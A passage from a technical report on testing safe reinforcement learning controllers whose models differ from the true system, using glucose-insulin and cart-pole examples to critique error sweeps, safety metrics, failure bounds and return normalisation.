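Percentages also do not show whether an error is dangerous. BiGlucose has the largest gap in the table, but the errors in its model are fairly safe ones. If insulin stays at a constant level, each of its three effects settles at a value proportional to $k_b/k_a$, the effect's strength divided by its decay rate. The estimated model overstates these values by factors of 2.9, 5.2 and 1.8, and it understates the total effect of a glucagon dose by 42%. An MPC with this model therefore predicts that insulin will lower glucose more than it does and that glucagon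 will raise it less than it does. Both errors tend to leave the patient's glucose higher than predicted, which is the safer direction when low glucose is the nearer danger.

### Prediction error over the planning horizon

A more comparable measure is the error in what the model predicts about the safety limit. The tester starts both simulators in the same state, applies the same actions to both, and compares the safety margins after $k$ steps:

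$$e_k = g(\tilde s_{t+k}) - g(s_{t+k}).$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the state in the estimated model and $s$ is the state in the true system. A positive $e_k$ means the model overestimates the margin. For an MPC, the relevant values of $k$ are those up to its planning horizon.

As an example, take a Glucose patient who starts at the baseline of 138 mg/dL, eats nothing, and receives one dose that raises blood insulin by 100 μU/mL. The published equations and parameters give these glucose levels:

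| Time after the dose | Estimated model | True system | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 133 mg/dL | 136 mg/dL | −3 |
| 60 min | 112 mg/dL | 122 mg/dL | −10 |
| 200 min | 97 mg/dL | 101 mg/dL | −4 |
| 1,000 min | 95 mg/dL | 84 mg/dL | +11 |

In the model, insulin acts too fast and wears off too soon. The model overpredicts the fall in glucose for the first four and a half hours and underpredicts it after that. At 1,000 minutes, the end of the MPC's horizon in this system, it overstates the margin above the lower limit by 11 mg/dL. A tester who looked only one hour ahead would miss this and conclude that the model is conservative.

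The table also shows that parameter errors can offset each other. The estimates of $p_2$ and $p_3$ are both about three times too high, but these errors nearly cancel in a dose's total effect, which is proportional to $p_3/(n p_2)$. The model still underestimates the total effect by 25%, mostly because of the error in $n$, and has a large error in timing.

Replanning corrects only part of this. Tian and colleagues feed only the observed glucose level back to the MPC, so it presumably takes the insulin level and its delayed effect from the estimated model. If that model treats insulin as gone while it is still acting, a new glucose reading doesn't put that insulin back into the plan.

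Prediction error depends on the states and actions used to measure it, and a learner keeps changing both as it trains. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set a safety filter's error margin using data from one policy, then checked how often that margin covered the actual error under trained policies. Coverage ranged from 0.3% to 95% depending on the policy. If a benchmark reports only one prediction error, measured before learning starts, that figure may therefore be quite different from the model's error on the states and actions the learner later reaches.

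A model with a small prediction error can also be wrong about what an action does. Suppose the true safety margin rises by 0.1 for each unit of action, while in the model it falls by 0.1. If the test actions all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the model's error never exceeds 0.02, but a safety filter using the model would push every correction the wrong way. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, warn of this problem in filters that calculate corrections by differentiating through a simulator. Their method instead learns the effect of each action on safety directly from recorded transitions. A tester could check for the problem by comparing how the two simulators respond to a small change in the action, as well as their predictions.

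### The sweep over $n$ and $p_2$

Testing a method at a single gap between the estimated and true parameters shows whether it fails there, but not how close it is to failing. Tian and colleagues therefore ran RL-AR, their combination of MPC and SAC, on Glucose patients whose true $n$ and $p_2$ were various fractions of the estimates, and counted the failures in the first 100 episodes. Failures appeared only when both parameters were at most 3/8 of their estimates.

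Low values are dangerous because insulin then stays in the blood longer and its effect fades more slowly, so each dose has a larger effect than the model predicts. The size of the difference depends on $p_3$, but the paper does not give the value of $p_3$ used in the sweep. At the edge of the failing region, where both ratios are 0.375, a dose has 7.1 times the predicted total effect if $p_3$ matches the estimated model, and 2.4 times if $p_3$ has its usual true value.

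The standard Glucose test has ratios of 0.35 for $p_2$ and 0.71 for $n$. The $p_2$ ratio is low enough for failures, so only the $n$ ratio keeps the test outside the failing region. If Tian and colleagues had chosen a true $n$ of 0.10 instead of 0.2, RL-AR would probably have failed in their main comparison too.

They attribute every failure in the sweep to the MPC acting on a misleading model. In one of the most extreme cases, with $n$ at 3/16 and $p_2$ at 1/4 of the estimates, the MPC failed at first. The weight on its actions then dropped quickly, and the learned policy took over and recovered. When the MPC worked well, the weight dropped more slowly because the learner had less to gain by departing from it. Reducing the MPC's weight is a sensible response to a bad model, but the learner needs some failures before it can do this, and the single-life setting allows none.

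### Sweeps that change the task as well as the error

Tian and colleagues varied the true system and kept the estimated model fixed. This setup mimics a series of new patients, but the difficulty of the task changes along with the error.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how strong this side effect can be. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues trained a policy that chooses both an action and how long to hold it. A safety filter predicts the next state with a linearised model and substitutes a backup controller's action if the prediction looks unsafe. After training, they multiplied the true mass by 0.7 or 1.3 and left the filter unchanged. The table shows the share of steps on which the filter intervened, over 100 episodes with a policy from one training seed.

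| System | 0.7 times the mass | Correct mass | 1.3 times the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30.48% | 0% | 4.99% |
| Cart-pole | 13.91% | 0% | 0.81% |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.14% |

The system stayed stable in every episode, so a failure count would have been zero in all nine cases and would have shown no effect from the wrong mass. Intervention rates are therefore worth recording in a sweep even when nothing fails.

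Equal errors in the two directions had very different effects, partly because a given torque accelerates a pendulum in inverse proportion to its mass. Reducing the mass by 30% increases the acceleration by 43%, while adding 30% reduces it by only 23%. The heavier systems were also easier to control, so a larger model error came with better results. Haroon and colleagues tested a simple controller that updates its action at fixed, long intervals. It lost control of the pendulum and the cart-pole within about three seconds when the mass was correct, but kept both stable for the full 50 seconds when the mass was 1.3 times as large.

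The same difficulty affects a friction test in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026). The models used a friction coefficient of 1.0, while the true value was lowered to 0.85 and then 0.70. At 0.85, the planner without a filter was unsafe on three of 16 obstacle layouts and the filtered system on none. At 0.70, the counts were seven and one. The filter probably helped, although 16 layouts are few and the difference at 0.70 had a p-value of 0.07. But a slippery floor is dangerous even when the controller's model has the correct friction, so the test can't show how much of the planner's unsafe behavior came from its wrong model.

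Varying the true conditions and the model's assumptions separately can show whether failures come from the conditions themselves or from the model's error. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) varied a vehicle's true tyre grip and the grip its safety filter assumed, each from 0.52 to 1.32, and ran 30 trials for each of 81 combinations. When the two values matched, the vehicle completed all 30 trials at every level of grip, so the failures at other combinations must come from the mismatch.

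The filter tolerated errors of about 0.10. With a true grip of 0.92, an assumed value 0.20 too low led to violations in 40% of trials, and one 0.20 too high led to violations in 43%. Errors of 0.30 in either direction raised the rate to roughly 90%. An optimistic filter, which assumed too much grip, intervened too rarely, and the vehicle left its corridor. A pessimistic filter intervened more often, but its cautious commands could also take the vehicle out of the corridor when it had better grip than expected. A pessimistic model is therefore not always safe. The vehicle has a limit on both sides, whereas in the insulin example at the start of the report, one direction of error did not affect safety because only low glucose was close.

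### Comparing the error with a built-in margin

If a method explicitly allows for some model error, a sweep over error sizes can test whether failures begin where the designer expects. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *ConDR* on a filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a worst-case disturbance can force a system into failure.

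The method gives each state $x$ a value $V$, the smallest safety margin the system would reach in the remaining time $\tau$ under the best control and the worst disturbance. A state is unsafe if $V \le 0$. Exact values are hard to compute for large systems, so Givens and colleagues train a neural network to stay below the true value. Besides starting from the correct margin and never exceeding it, the network has to satisfy

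$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} \le H(x, \nabla V),$$

where $H$ is the rate at which the system's motion changes $V$ under the best control and the worst disturbance. The true $H$ is unknown, so they use $\hat H$ from the estimated model and demand a little more:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} \le \hat H(x, \nabla V) - \varepsilon.$$

If $\hat H$ differs from $H$ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the first inequality still holds for the true system, and the filter never classifies an unsafe state as safe. This difference is also a useful measure of model mismatch, because it is unaffected by errors in the predicted motion that leave the safety value unchanged.

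In the test, one aircraft tries to avoid a pursuer. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster by a fraction $M$ and the evader slower by the same fraction, without giving the filter this information. They trained filters with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each filter's collision rate stayed roughly at its original level until $M$ reached about the size of the filter's margin, then rose. The filter with no margin got worse almost as quickly as DeepReach, the earlier method on which ConDR builds.

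Even with the correct speeds and a margin of 0.02, the aircraft collided in 4.7% of runs in the three-dimensional version of the system and 9.6% in the six-dimensional version. The starting positions were some distance from a collision, but nobody had checked that the aircraft could avoid one from all of them. The network also satisfies its inequality only approximately, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the trained filter.

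The close match between $M$ and the margin is partly a coincidence of units, because $M$ is a fraction of a speed, whereas $\varepsilon$ limits an error in a rate of change. With faster aircraft, the same $M$ would change $H$ more, and collisions would presumably start to rise at a smaller $M$. The more general result is that a larger margin tolerated a larger error.

The margin that provides this tolerance also makes the filter treat more safe states as dangerous. In the three-dimensional system, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.962 with no margin to 0.929 with a margin of 0.02, and it kept falling roughly in proportion to the margin. A sweep should report this overlap next to the collisions.

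### Errors that no parameter can fix

The estimated model in any of these parameter tests would be exact with the correct parameter values, but structural mismatch remains at any values. A tester could create it from Tian and colleagues' systems by making BiGlucose the true patient, switching off glucagon, and giving the learner the three-equation Glucose model. In the Glucose model, insulin enters the blood at once, and just after a dose its effect grows in proportion to the time $t$. In BiGlucose, the dose first passes through two compartments under the skin, and the effect initially grows in proportion to $t^3$. Changing $n$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ can bring the two curves closer but can't make them equal.

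A wrong parameter causes the same error whenever the system takes the same action in the same state, so a learner can correct for it. A random disturbance, such as a gust of wind or an unplanned snack, doesn't repeat in this way, so a controller can only keep a safety margin for it.

Haroon and colleagues also tested disturbances. On the pendulum, a constant torque of 0.5 newton metres, a quarter of the controller's maximum, made the filter intervene on 89% of steps. On the two-dimensional quadrotor, unexpected changes in thrust had almost no effect. This result shows little about the method's robustness, because those changes push the drone up or down and barely affect its tilt, which is what the filter limits.

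A policy that is robust to one kind of error may not be robust to another. Ju and colleagues tested a four-legged robot with noisy actions, sudden pushes and uneven ground. One baseline, a PPO policy, was trained in simulations with randomly varied properties, a common way to prepare a robot for an inaccurate model. But its success rate collapsed even when action noise was infrequent.

Drift is a change in the true system over time, as when a patient becomes less sensitive to insulin. Old data then no longer match the system. If a parameter falls by 1% of its original value per episode and a learner averages over its last 20 episodes, its estimate will be too high by about 10% of that original value. RL-AR stores its past transitions and samples from them at random, so outdated data could distort what it learns for a long time. Tian and colleagues keep each true system fixed during learning,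 so they don't test the effect of drift.

*Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) describes a sampling-based MPC that compares its model with the real system as it runs. As the mismatch grows, the controller tightens its safety limits and averages over more of its sampled plans instead of relying on the few that look best. Much of this design's value would not show in a test with a constant error, because a fixed margin of the right size might work as well.

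Tests where the model is wrong only in its parameters favour methods that assume the right equations. Such a method's model is exact once it has found a few numbers, three for Glucose. A more flexible method needs more data to reach the same accuracy and gains nothing from its flexibility. Tian and colleagues argue against tuning the parameters of an MPC's model, but their main tests can't settle this, because all the gaps are in the parameters and none of the methods they compare tunes its model. RL-AR benefits too, since its MPC plans with equations of the right form.

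### Who chooses the gap

Researchers who build their own tests can choose which parameters are wrong, by how much and in which direction. Some of these choices come from existing work. For example, Tian and colleagues did not have to pick the uncertain parameters for the reactor, because the do-mpc example already labels $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as uncertain. They name no source for their Cart Pole values, which happen to leave the combined mass of the cart and pole unchanged. Nothing suggests that they intended this, but a reader who knew only that the pole's mass was wrong by a factor of three would expect a much harder test.

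A sweep reduces this freedom because the researcher can't present only a convenient point. It works best if every method faces the same grid and the grid extends far enough for each method to fail. With many parameters, a full grid is impossible: five values for each of BiGlucose's 15 mismatched parameters would make about 30 billion combinations. A tester could instead scale the whole gap with one number $\lambda$:

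$$\theta_i(\lambda) = \tilde\theta_i \left(\frac{\theta_i}{\tilde\theta_i}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $\tilde\theta_i$ is the estimated value of a parameter and $\theta_i$ the published true value. There is no mismatch at $\lambda = 0$, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the published test. In Glucose, $n$ would not fall to 3/8 of its estimate until $\lambda$ was about 2.9. The first failures might come earlier or later than that, since $p_3$ would change as well, but one curve per method would show which of them fails first.

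The tester still has to choose the range of a sweep. Haroon and colleagues trained a second policy on masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times the correct value, and at 0.7 times the correct mass, the filter's interventions fell from 30.48% to zero on the pendulum and from 13.91% to 0.16% on the cart-pole. Both test masses lay inside the training range, so this sweep shows how the policy handles errors it was trained on. Masses of 0.5 or 1.5 times the correct value would have tested it on larger errors than those in its training. In medicine, a tester could rely less on judgement by fitting the estimated model to one group of virtual patients and drawing the true patients at random from another, so that the model's errors would reflect differences between patients.

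## How safety during training and final return are scored

A comparison of learners depends on how the tester turns each training run into numbers. Take a run of $N$ episodes in which episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps. Step $t$ has a cost $c_{i,t}$, usually 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $C_i = \sum_t c_{i,t}$ is the episode's total cost. These are the main measures of training-time safety:

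| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Failed episodes | $\sum_i F_i$, where $F_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ crosses a safety limit and 0 if not |
| Summed cost | $\sum_i C_i$ |
| Cost rate | $\sum_i C_i \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ |
| Share of time in violation | number of steps with $g(s) < 0$, divided by $\sum_i T_i$ |
| Filter interventions | number of steps on which the safety filter changes the learner's action |
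| Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i M_i$, where $M_i$ is the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in episode $i$ |

### What the simple counts miss

Tian and colleagues count failed episodes among the first 100. This is easy to understand, but a brief dip past the limit counts the same as a fatal overdose. The count also leaves out later failures, so a learner that first fails in episode 101 gets a perfect score. CPO failed all 100 episodes in every run on the reactor, and the count doesn't measure how much worse it might have done in a longer test.

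Summed cost accounts for how long each violation lasts, but it grows with the length of training, so it compares runs of different lengths poorly. The cost rate corrects for this by dividing summed cost by the number of training steps. Ray and colleagues recommend it because fewer unsafe steps mean a lower rate, and because it is easy to compare with a budget. For example, if the budget is 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, a run that stays within it on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

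They admit that a long run can "average away" early harm. If a learner takes 500 unsafe steps in its first 10,000 and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 5% at that point to 0.05% after a million steps, although the harm to the patient is the same. For a single-life test, the total cost over a fixed period is the better measure.

If each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the cost rate equals the share of time in violation. The two measures differ if the cost depends on severity. Suppose the cost of each step with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL is the size of the shortfall. Six steps at 65 mg/dL then have a total cost of 30, the same as one step at 40 mg/dL, but the patient spends six times as long in violation.

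Some researchers count episodes over budget instead of unsafe steps. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes that exceed the cost limit $d$, together with the average excess in those episodes:

$$\text{magnitude} = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{i} \max(0,\, C_i - d),$$

where $N_v$ is the number of episodes over the limit. The magnitude is misleading by itself. A run with one episode 100 over the limit has a magnitude of 100. If nine more episodes go over by 1, the magnitude falls to 10.9, although the run has become less safe. Multiplying the magnitude by the share of episodes over the limit solves this, because the product is the average excess over all episodes.

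*CSPO* (2026) counts the training epochs that exceed the limit, but only after the first 30% of the training budget. It also measures how long the learner takes to get back under the limit. These figures describe how stable a method is once it has learned something, but they omit the early period when a learner with no experience of the patient is most likely to do harm.

The number of filter interventions measures how often the filter's model predicts danger. If the model is too optimistic, the filter can intervene rarely while the true system fails often, as happened to the vehicle whose filter assumed too much tyre grip. A small correction also counts as much as a complete reversal, so a tester should record the average size of the change as well. RL-AR has no filter interventions to count because it blends two actions at every step, but its weight $\beta(s)$ similarly shows how much the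 learner still depends on the MPC.

### Bursts of unsafe steps

EMCC is meant to show whether unsafe steps occur singly or in clusters, which none of these measures shows. The table compares three invented runs of 100 days, each with 144 ten-minute steps per day. In run A, the patient has three separate unsafe steps every day. In run B, every tenth day has 30 unsafe steps in a row, lasting five hours, and the other days have none. Run C has the same ten bad days, but they are consecutive.

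| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Cost rate | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Days with a violation | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| EMCC | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest violation rate in any 1,000 steps | 2.1% | 3.0% | 21% |

The cost rate does not distinguish the runs. Run A looks the most dangerous by number of bad days but the safest by EMCC. A doctor would probably agree with the EMCC ranking, since five hours of low glucose is much worse than a few short dips.

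EMCC has weaknesses too. It averages over episodes, so a run with a single five-hour spell in 100 days has an EMCC of only 0.3, lower than run A's. Also reporting the longest spell in the whole run would reveal that spell. One safe step splits a spell in two, so a single reading of 71 mg/dL in the middle of a night of low glucose could halve that night's score. EMCC also doesn't distinguish a glucose level of 69 mg/dL from one of 40.

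The last row of the table uses a measure called PeakRisk, from *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If $v_k$ is 1 when step $k$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, PeakRisk is

$$\max_t \; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t} v_k,$$

with a window $W$ of 1,000 steps. It separates run C from run B, which EMCC does not. But the tester has to choose a window that suits the system, since 1,000 steps is about a week in the glucose systems and 20 seconds in Cart Pole.

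The same paper measures the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after the system changes, and again from 3,000 to 5,000 steps. A tester could use the same windows after a learner moves from the estimated model to the true system. A high early rate and a low later one would mean that the learner adapts, but that the patient is exposed to frequent violations while it does.

Published results on Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium show that the choice of measure can matter. Ray and colleagues compared Lagrangian versions of PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. Averaged over 18 tasks, the TRPO version had the smaller violation at the end of training (0.018 against 0.026, where plain PPO scores 1), but the PPO version had the lower cost rate over all of training (0.245 against 0.265). With three seeds per task, neither difference is convincing. Ji and colleagues looked at how costs varied during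 training, which an average can hide. The Lagrangian version of PPO spent more of its training both far above and far below the limit than CPO did. A variant of the Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty more smoothly earned similar returns in training and was far above the limit less often.

*CRAX* (2026) scores safety during training by averaging the amount by which costs exceed the budget and dividing it by the budget. A score of 0.5 means the average excess was half the budget. The method P3O ranked first on average learning efficiency but had the largest violations on seven of the eight tasks.

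Ray and colleagues argue against measures that count only cost above the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk, whether or not they fall within the budget. The *CRAX* score is also undefined for a hard limit, because it divides by the budget, which is then zero.

### What zero failures shows

Suppose a method has no failures in five runs of 100 episodes, as RL-AR did on Tian and colleagues' four main systems. If every episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of 500 clean episodes is $(1-p)^{500}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

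$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%.$$

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of episodes.

But episodes in the same run are not independent. They share a seed, and the learner in episode 60 is the learner from episode 59 with a few more updates. Only the five runs are independent, so the safer calculation treats each run as one trial. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a new run contains at least one failure is

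$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%.$$

The two bounds agree if episodes are independent, because a 0.6% risk per episode gives a 45% risk of at least one failure over 100 episodes. If they are not independent, only the 45% bound still holds. For example, if 40% of seeds produced a learner that fails in every episode, the average risk per episode would be 40%, but five runs would still all be clean about 8% of the time, so the result would not rule this out.

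Only more runs can lower the upper bound. A tester needs 59 clean runs to bring it below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. This is a lot of computing for a slow simulator but should be manageable for a cart-pole.

Long test phases can give a false sense of precision for the same reason. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each method has ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. If none of a method's 10,000 episodes failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03% per independent episode, but the chance that a new training run produces an unsafe policy could still be as high as 26%. The paper also reports the safety rate of the worst seed, which is useful because an average can hide an unsafe policy. Nine perfect policies and one that fails in 10% of its episodes have an average safety rate of 99%, which understates the risk to a patient treated with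 the tenth policy.

All these bounds apply only to new seeds on the same test. Tian and colleagues' main Glucose test has one simulated patient, one meal and one set of model errors, so running more seeds cannot show how often the method would fail on other patients.

### Scoring the final policy

Tian and colleagues measure the final return with exploration noise switched off. If the reward falls by $k(a - a^*)^2$ when the action $a$ differs from the best action $a^*$, zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma^2$ lowers the expected reward by $k\sigma^2$ per step, and switching off the noise avoids this loss. This is the right score for a controller that will stop learning. A controller that must keep adapting to a patient may still need to explore, which would make its return in use lower than the measured one.

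Dulac-Arnold and colleagues average results over the last 100 training episodes, with exploration still on. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) stops updating the learner's networks and averages results over ten test episodes. Ten episodes may be enough to estimate the return, but they are too few to assess safety, because a policy that is unsafe in one episode out of 20 has a 60% chance of getting through all ten without a violation.

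*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning problems, compares the reward in the last training epoch with the reward in the final evaluation and reports large gaps. A gap may arise only because the evaluation omits exploration noise, or because the policy was still changing when training stopped.

Returns from different systems have different scales, so researchers often divide them by the return of a reference algorithm. Ji and colleagues divide each return by that of PPO, which ignores costs, and each cost by the limit of 25. A normalized return of 0.8 and a normalized cost of 0.9 then mean 80% of PPO's return and 90% of the permitted cost.

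PPO sometimes does badly, which makes scores measured relative to its return misleading. On a task where a simple robot pushes a box, a safe learning method called RCPO scored 5.30, or more than five times PPO's return. A method that respects a cost limit should not be able to earn that much more than a good method that ignores it, so PPO had most likely failed to learn the task well. This one score changes which method ranks higher on average. Over the 20 navigation tasks, RCPO's mean score is 0.78 and that of the TRPO-based Lagrangian method is 0.64, but without the box-pushing task the means are 0.55 and 0.63.

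Dividing by a reference also requires positive returns. Tian and colleagues' rewards are never positive, so if the reference earned −100 and a better controller −50, the better controller would score 0.5. A safer formula is

$$\frac{J - J_0}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_0},$$

where $J$ is the controller's return, $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's and $J_0$ is that of a poor controller, for example one that never gives insulin. The poor controller then scores 0 and the reference scores 1, whatever the sign of the rewards. The reference still has to be good at the task.

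Ray and colleagues also normalise violations, dividing each method's excess over the limit by PPO's excess. If PPO stays within the limit, they divide by 0.000001 to avoid dividing by zero. A single unsafe step over the limit would then score a million, so this formula suits only tasks where PPO clearly violates the limit.

### What happens when a failure ends the episode

Tian and colleagues stop an episode at the first failure. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, every failed episode has exactly one unsafe step. The summed cost then equals the number of failures, and EMCC equals the share of episodes that fail, so neither measure shows how long a violation would have lasted.

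When episodes end early, learners with the same number of episodes also get different amounts of experience. If a full cart-pole episode lasts 500 steps, a learner that always drops the pole after 20 steps gets 2,000 steps of data from 100 episodes, while one that never fails gets 50,000. Given the other 48,000 steps, the failing learner might improve greatly, or it might fail another 2,400 times. A fairer comparison would give both learners the same number of steps and plot failures against steps as well as episodes.

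The return is also distorted, because short episodes tend to have higher returns when rewards are never positive. At −1 per step, an episode that fails after 20 steps has a return of −20, while a complete 500-step episode has a return of −500. Tian and colleagues therefore divide the return by the episode's length, which gives −1 in both cases. This removes the advantage of failing early, but the score no longer reflects that one controller kept the pole up 25 times as long. A controller that earned −0.9 per step before dropping the pole would still score higher than one that earned −1 per step and never dropped it.

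The penalty for failure, which is 100,000 in Glucose, also affects the normalised return. If the average includes the failing step, a failure at step 10 lowers the normalised return by 10,000 and a failure at step 100 lowers it by 1,000. Differences between safe controllers are much smaller, since the penalty for a step at 60 mg/dL is only 3.37. A curve that averages several runs could drop sharply because one of them failed, and a reader could not tell this from the return alone.

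### When a penalty mixes the two scores

A large penalty inside the reward also determines how much extra return can offset a failure. Suppose one Glucose controller never fails and has a total return of −400 per episode. Another has −200 but fails once in 1,000 episodes. The penalty lowers the second controller's average by $100{,}000/1{,}000 = 100$, to −300, so it still ranks higher. It would rank lower only if it failed more than once in 500 episodes. In Cart Pole the penalty is 10,000, so failing once in 1,000 episodes would lower the average by only 10. Nothing suggests that anyone chose these penalties by deciding how much return should offset one failure.

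The average is also unreliable when failures are rare. Over 100 test episodes, the second controller has a 90% chance of never failing, in which case its measured average return would be −200. If it failed once, the average would be about −1,200.

Ray and colleagues object to using fixed penalties in training as well. A designer cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the learner behaves dangerously, and if too large, the learner may learn nothing. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not make the earlier policies safe.

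A score that mixes task performance and safety is less misleading if the separate numbers are also available. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) adds the task cost and the safety penalty into one training score, but also reports the share of 100 test episodes with any violation. Readers can use that share to tell whether a poor score could have come from slow work or from collisions.

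*SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a different mixture called safe reward:

$$\frac{Z_1 R_1 + Z_2 R_2 + \dots + Z_N R_N}{N}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $Z_i$ is 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 if it had any. An unsafe episode contributes zero, however well the learner did the task. This penalizes unsafe episodes when returns are positive. With Tian and colleagues' rewards, where zero is the best possible return, every unsafe episode would get a perfect score. *SB-TRPO* also reports the share of episodes with no cost, which does not have this problem.

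### Ranking methods on both scores

A common rule is to discard every policy over the cost limit and rank the rest by return. This prevents extra reward from making up for breaking the limit, but it means a small difference in cost can decide the ranking. On a task where a car drives to a series of goals, Ji and colleagues' TRPO-based Lagrangian method had a return of 0.82 and a cost of 1.09, or about 27 unsafe steps per episode. RCPO had a return of 0.55 and a cost of 0.86, or about 22 unsafe steps. Since the limit was 25 steps, RCPO had the best permitted policy, though a few unlucky episodes could have changed that result.

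Ray and colleagues also rank every policy that satisfies the constraint above every policy that breaks it. Among policies that satisfy it, one ranks above another only if it is better on either final return or cost rate during training, and at least as good on the other. This ranking accounts for safety during training, but it often doesn't determine which of two methods is better.

A plot of return against harm shows the trade-off without forcing a choice between them. *SafeOR-Gym* first picks out the methods that no other method beats on both axes, then combines normalised reward and violation using an adjustable weight. It warns that normalisation can shrink large differences in violation. For example, dividing violations of 10 and 30 by the largest value gives scores of 0.33 and 1. Adding a third method with a violation of 3,000 changes those scores to 0.003 and 0.01, which nearly removes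 the difference between the first two methods.

Many methods have a setting that trades return for safety, so a plot of return against safety should show them as curves. *SB-TRPO* varied its setting, and the results fell roughly on a straight line, with most competing methods below it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one setting, where the winner may just have struck a different balance between return and safety.

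Regret takes the whole learning process into account. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{1}{R^*}\Big[K R^* - \sum_{i=0}^{K} R_i\Big],$$

where $R^*$ is the final average return of the best algorithm in the comparison and $K$ is the episode at which the learner converges. They count a learner as converged when more than half of the episodes in a sliding window reach the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for $R^*$. The result is the return lost while learning, in units of one episode by the best policy. A regret of 300 means that the learner gave up as much as 300 good episodes would have earned.

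They also measure instability, the percentage of later episodes that fall below the same threshold. (Their printed formula instead counts the episodes at or above it.) A better algorithm raises $R^*$ and therefore every other algorithm's regret, as they intend. But their regret covers only the return, so a learner could have low regret and still injure the patient repeatedly. When returns are negative, regret has to be divided by the absolute value of $R^*$, or a larger loss would give a lower regret.

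These rules can lead to different winners. The next table shows three invented learners, each trained for 1,000 episodes with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

| | Slow learner | Careful learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Final cost per episode | 24 | 10 | 27 |
| Average return during training | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| Average cost during training | 60 | 12 | 30 |

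If only policies within the limit qualify, the slow learner ranks first, with a final return of 90 compared with the careful learner's 80. On a plot of final return against final cost, none of the three learners is better than another on both axes. Over all 1,000 episodes, the fast learner has the lowest regret at 105, compared with 263 for the careful learner and 474 for the slow learner. The careful learner has the lowest summed cost at 12,000 unsafe steps, compared with 30,000 and 60,000 for the other two.

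For a safety-critical system, the careful learner is the most sensible choice of the three, but a ranking based only on final policies would not have picked it. Under a strict single-life rule, none of the three is acceptable. Testers should therefore choose the ranking rule before running the comparison, and report the training-time and final scores separately so that readers can apply a different rule.

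### Harm outside the recorded run

A method has usually been run on the true system before the published run, because most learners have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone has to choose before training. Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues searched a grid of values for each algorithm. Failures during tuning harm nobody in simulation, but they still matter if the test is supposed to show what would happen to a real patient.

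Suppose a researcher tries 12 combinations of settings on the true system, running each one five times for 100 episodes. If 5% of these 6,000 episodes fail, the search causes 300 failures. The researcher then publishes results for only the best combination, which had no failures, so the published results leave out all 300.

The search also makes that zero-failure result less convincing. If every combination has a 30% chance of at least one failure in a run, a given combination has a 17% chance of five clean runs. The chance that at least one of the 12 combinations has five clean runs is 89%, assuming their results are independent. The researcher should therefore run the chosen combination again with new seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats tuning as part of the method and asks researchers to state whether safety influenced the choice of settings and whether the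 final evaluation reuses the runs used to choose them.

Tian and colleagues use the same learning settings for RL-AR in all their main tests and give the other methods the same network structure and training parameters. This limits how much they could have tailored RL-AR to each system, although its MPC plans 100 steps ahead in Glucose and 20 in the other systems. The comparison may still be unfair, because settings that suit RL-AR may not suit CPO. They do not describe how they chose the settings, so readers can't tell how many failures occurred before the runs for which they report zero failures.

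Evaluation can also cause harm. Huang and colleagues calculate their cost rate from training steps and leave out test episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* runs ten episodes at regular intervals to decide which version of each policy to keep. On a real system, each of those episodes would put someone at risk, including the ones that reveal a bad version. Ray and colleagues say a measure of safety during exploration should cover all of the agent's actual experience.

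The two-simulator test can avoid most of this. The researcher can choose every setting on the estimated model, where failures are harmless, then fix the settings and count every step on the true system. The settings may be worse because the model is wrong, but a doctor with a new patient would have the same problem.

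## What the comparisons found

A learner can ignore the estimated model, practise on it, start from a controller that plans with it, plan with it directly, or use it to check each action. In most of the comparisons below, methods that used a model while acting broke far fewer safety limits than methods that learned only from experience. It is less clear whether learning made any model-based controller safer.

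### Starting from the model's controller

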